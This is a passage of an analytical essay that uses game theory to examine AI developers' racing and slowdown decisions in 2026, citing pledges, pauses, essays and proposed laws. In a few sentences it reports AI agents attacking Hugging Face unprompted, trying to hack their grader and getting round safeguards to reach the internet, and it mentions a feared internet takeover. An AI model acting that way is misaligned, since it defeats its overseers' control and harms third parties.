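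That conclusion combines two beliefs. Believing that rivals won't stop lowers p, while believing that AGI is close and will transform the world makes the prize for being first look larger. If the second belief raises the value of racing alone from 3 to 5, the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, and the rivals would race even if they trusted each other completely. So doubt about AGI could reduce the pressure to race even among companies that don't trust one another.

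Predictions also attract money. Clark said in 2025 that he saw no technical obstacles to AI's progress as long as people gave it the resources to grow, and that the leading developers were betting on this with their spending. That spending supplies a large part of the resources his prediction assumes.

Companies have some interest in making their technology sound inevitable. Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compares two essays from autumn 2024, *The Intelligence Age* by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Altman's essay is confident and about a thousand words long, while Amodei's is full of qualifications and runs to about ten thousand. Barkett finds four moves in both. Each writer denies being a prophet but prophesies, presents AGI as the next stage of history, acknowledges risks within a hopeful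 story, and makes companies like his own seem indispensable. According to Barkett, neither essay considers a future in which AI develops more slowly or under other institutions.

Barkett doesn't claim that the essays persuaded anyone, and a close reading of two texts couldn't show that they did. Rival developers are the most likely to act on such a message, but they have much better evidence about one another, such as chip orders and job offers. Rhetoric therefore probably matters more for politicians and the public, who decide whether to attempt regulation.

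Expecting a singularity can also make one less likely. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which reactions to an expected technological singularity become strong enough to speed up, restrict or prevent AI development. He mentions hunger strikes against advanced AI, attempts to sabotage training data, and the 2023 strike in which American screenwriters demanded rules on AI. He accepts that such protests are currently too small to stop AI, and that failed resistance might strengthen the companies. His theory leaves open how strong a reaction must be and when it would come, so it adds possible futures but can't be used to predict which is likely.

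### "If we don't, someone else will"

Developers who fear AI often justify building it by saying that others would build it anyway. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this kind of excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). A typical case is a scientist offered a job developing chemical weapons who knows that someone else will take it if he refuses. Glover took the excuse seriously because he thought the consequences of an act matter, and he doubted that people should refuse merely to avoid being involved themselves. But he argued that people who use the excuse often overlook some consequences. A refusal may encourage others to refuse, and taking the job may make such work seem more acceptable.

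Glover also described a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are about to eat lunch, each from a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit steals one villager's bowl, each has plainly done harm. If each instead takes one bean from every bowl, the villagers still lose all their lunches, but none of them could notice the difference one bandit makes. Glover thought it absurd to conclude that the second raid was harmless, and he held each bandit responsible for a hundredth of the total harm.

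A single company's contribution to the speed of AI development is usually large enough to matter. Suppose five equal developers would reach a dangerous capability in 24 months, and that speed rises with the square root of the number of developers because they partly duplicate one another's work. If one leaves and the others don't expand, the capability arrives about three months later. The second departure adds four months, the third seven and the fourth almost sixteen. The excuse that leaving would make little difference is therefore most convincing for the first company that considers it, and weakens with each departure.

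The replacement may also be more or less careful than the original. Amodei relies on such a difference in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he says he founded Anthropic on the theory that it could make the whole industry safer than it would be without the company. He calls this a "Race to the Top". When new employees choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

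This is a claim about payoffs, since a careful company would get better staff. It is plausible, but Amodei supports it only with his own recruiting experience. It also weakens the excuse, because a company that can make its rivals more careful can presumably make them faster too. Amodei admits this tension, writing that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the field.

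### Pledges and pauses, February to September 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor and Transformer reported that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would reason the same way. If developers are instead in an assurance game, the withdrawal gave Anthropic's rivals less reason to expect restraint.

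Anthropic's actions in those months were more cautious than its policy. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the software developer's blog Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Holding back a release doesn't necessarily pause research, because a company can keep using the model internally.

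In July, employees of AI companies published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". That month, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during a test without being asked to. Amodei describes agents sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the system that graded them. He fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable group with similar aims could take over much of the internet.

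OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks, Axios reported in August. At the end of that month, Anthropic said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the situation to a yellow flag in Formula 1, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. He acknowledged that the AI companies had no formal agreement. Racing also has officials who can see every car and penalize anyone who overtakes.

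Amodei's September essay proposed something closer to this. Its first step gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees so they can check whether a company keeps its promises, much as some banks have government supervisors working inside them. Anthropic committed to this step regardless of what others did. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the third is to seek agreement with authoritarian governments. Altman said he agreed on the need to pace frontier AI development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

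Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He now believes that spending an extra year or two on making AI reliable could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reason to value slowing down together more than before, even if the value of racing hasn't changed.

Later in September, an OpenAI model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably kept to its permitted tasks during tests.

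In the same week, on 25 September, the United States announced a dialogue with China on advanced AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Four days later, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The companies agreed to internal controls and outside auditors, but the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it.

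### A six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) notes that smaller research projects continue and will make up for some of the lost time, and that Anthropic may extend the delay if security hasn't improved enough by January.

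Six weeks is 6% to 12% of the extra year or two that Amodei wants. It is also slightly shorter than the average time one company has recently held the lead.

Anthropic also began to test a 14-day wait after training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, it won't use the model for research that makes later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and security work. Suppose a company trains such a model every 48 days, and each one makes research 20% faster than the previous one does. The wait would then reduce the average speed of research by only about 5%, because researchers would still have the previous model. The wait may be more valuable for giving people time to study a new model before it helps build the next one than for slowing research.

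Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets out his five principles for legislation:

- Companies would have to assess risks before they train a new frontier model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
- Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and regulators could stop the training or use of one that posed an unacceptable risk.
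- Companies would have to admit independent evaluators.
- After a large gain in capability, companies would have to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a model to improve its successors, and regulators could extend the wait.
- Models above a given level of capability would have to meet matching safety standards, or regulators could block them.

Like the three-month testing rule in the growth model, such a wait would still leave room for very fast growth.

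OpenAI's leaders published their own proposal on the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want limits on how far machine intelligence may exceed human intelligence, which society could relax as safety methods improve. Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it and lose human control. Fisher and Severini cite a 2021 essay in which Altman called the future that AI would bring "unstoppable", so at least OpenAI's language has changed.

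Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI also asked for common standards, so that companies that take longer over safety don't lose out to faster ones. OpenAI said its September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. If so, the company would rather slow down with its rivals than alone, a preference that players have in both games.

### Why a promise may not be enough

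Companies in an assurance game want to know whether a rival's announcement reveals anything about its plans. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival sincerely wants to slow down, and that a sincere rival would announce a pause 80% of the time and an insincere one 20% of the time. An announcement should raise the developer's confidence to 80%, which is enough for it to slow down too. If an insincere rival would announce a pause 60% of the time, perhaps because announcing one is easy and looks good, the developer's confidence rises only to 57%, and it keeps racing.

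The blog Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic's delay is easy to claim, because nobody outside the company saw the original date or will see when training starts, and Anthropic decides for itself when its safety work is good enough. On 26 October, the company had already listed a delay of more than a month among the risks to investors in the document it filed before selling shares to the public. The blog accepts that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in that document would carry legal risk.

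The delay didn't obviously hurt Anthropic's share price. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a longer, Chinese-language version of the article, reports that the shares rose 16% on the day of the essay. Tech Trenches notes that funds which follow the MSCI indexes had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay. UA.News also quotes the Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, who thinks a slowdown would suit the AI companies because each more capable model costs so much more than the last. If he is right, racing is less profitable than outsiders assume. A slowdown would reduce orders for Nvidia, which sells the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, disagrees that the industry needs one.

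A joint promise to slow down could also break American competition law, because competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. UA.News reports that OpenAI asked members of Congress whether a coordinated slowdown would be legal, and Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. The law may therefore penalize the companies for choosing the outcome that is best for them jointly in both games. An exemption would remove that penalty, but it could also help the largest companies keep out smaller ones, which critics already suspect is a motive behind Anthropic's proposals.

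### Which steps changed payoffs or beliefs

| Step in 2026 | Effect on payoffs | Effect on beliefs about rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withdraws its pause pledge | None | Less reason to expect it to stop |
| Employees' open letter | Small, unless employees act on it | Some evidence of support inside the companies |
| Summer and September pauses | None for rivals | Both companies will stop some work after an incident |
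| Outside evaluators | None directly | Potentially large, if they can report what they find |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | None for rivals | Some, though the model had failed OpenAI's own tests |
| US–China incident channel and dialogue | None | Small, since it covers incidents and not the pace of research |
| White House accord | None, since nobody can enforce it | Little or none until auditors start to report |
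| Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait | None for rivals | Small, because outsiders can't check them |
| Proposed legislation | Large if Congress passes it, none so far | Little or none so far |

By early December, none of these steps had worsened the payoff for a company that kept racing. The Hugging Face attack probably changed payoffs more than any of them did, because it made hurried development look more dangerous to the developers. The steps that changed beliefs mostly concern Anthropic and OpenAI, but in an assurance game with five or six players, each needs confidence that all the others will slow down.

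The outside evaluators are the most promising of these steps. Amodei says that Anthropic has started working with them. If evaluators worked inside every leading company and could tell the others about a broken promise, the companies would discover cheating sooner. This might even make slowing down stable in a prisoner's dilemma, if the companies expected to keep competing for long enough. But a company can dismiss evaluators it admitted voluntarily, which is presumably why Amodei wants the law to require them.

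One company's decision to slow down can still matter if the others have different thresholds for following. If one of five developers slows regardless, a second slows once at least one other has, a third once two have, and so on, all five end up slowing. But if the first developer also waits for another to slow, none of them does. Anthropic's commitment on evaluators had this kind of effect when OpenAI promised to match it. In the days after Anthropic announced the delay in pretraining and the 14-day wait, no company is known to have matched either.

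### New models in the same months

The companies kept releasing more capable models while calling for caution. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after restarting its largest training run. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon the day after the White House accord. In November, Yicai reported that OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Cyber, with a "Critical" rating for its hacking abilities. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading.

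The overall trend hadn't slowed by September either. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, compared with the 14 or 15 Epoch AI gives for the period since 2024.

Companies had trained most of these models before they paused, so these figures don't show that the pauses failed. Releases reflect work done months earlier. UA.News cites an estimate that if Anthropic's delay continues past January, the effects might appear in the second half of 2027. A better early sign would be how much computing power companies use to train new models, but outsiders can't observe this reliably.

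### Slowing down with China

Even if all American companies agreed to slow down, Chinese developers would be free to continue. Amodei considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it.

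Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees about how much time safety requires. He works at the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI, and believes that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the United States would need an international agreement to take that long. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and convince the Chinese government that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, the United States would resume, but only as fast as it needed to stay ahead.

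Lifland's plan fits the assurance game, in which a visible pause that gives up some of the American lead could make China confident enough to slow down too. If China instead values winning alone more than a joint slowdown, the pause would only shorten that lead, so his plan includes a way to end the pause. How much of the lead the United States would lose depends on how long the pause lasts and how soon American officials could tell that China wasn't responding. An incident channel would do little to help them tell, because a country can report every accident honestly and still train new models as fast as it can.
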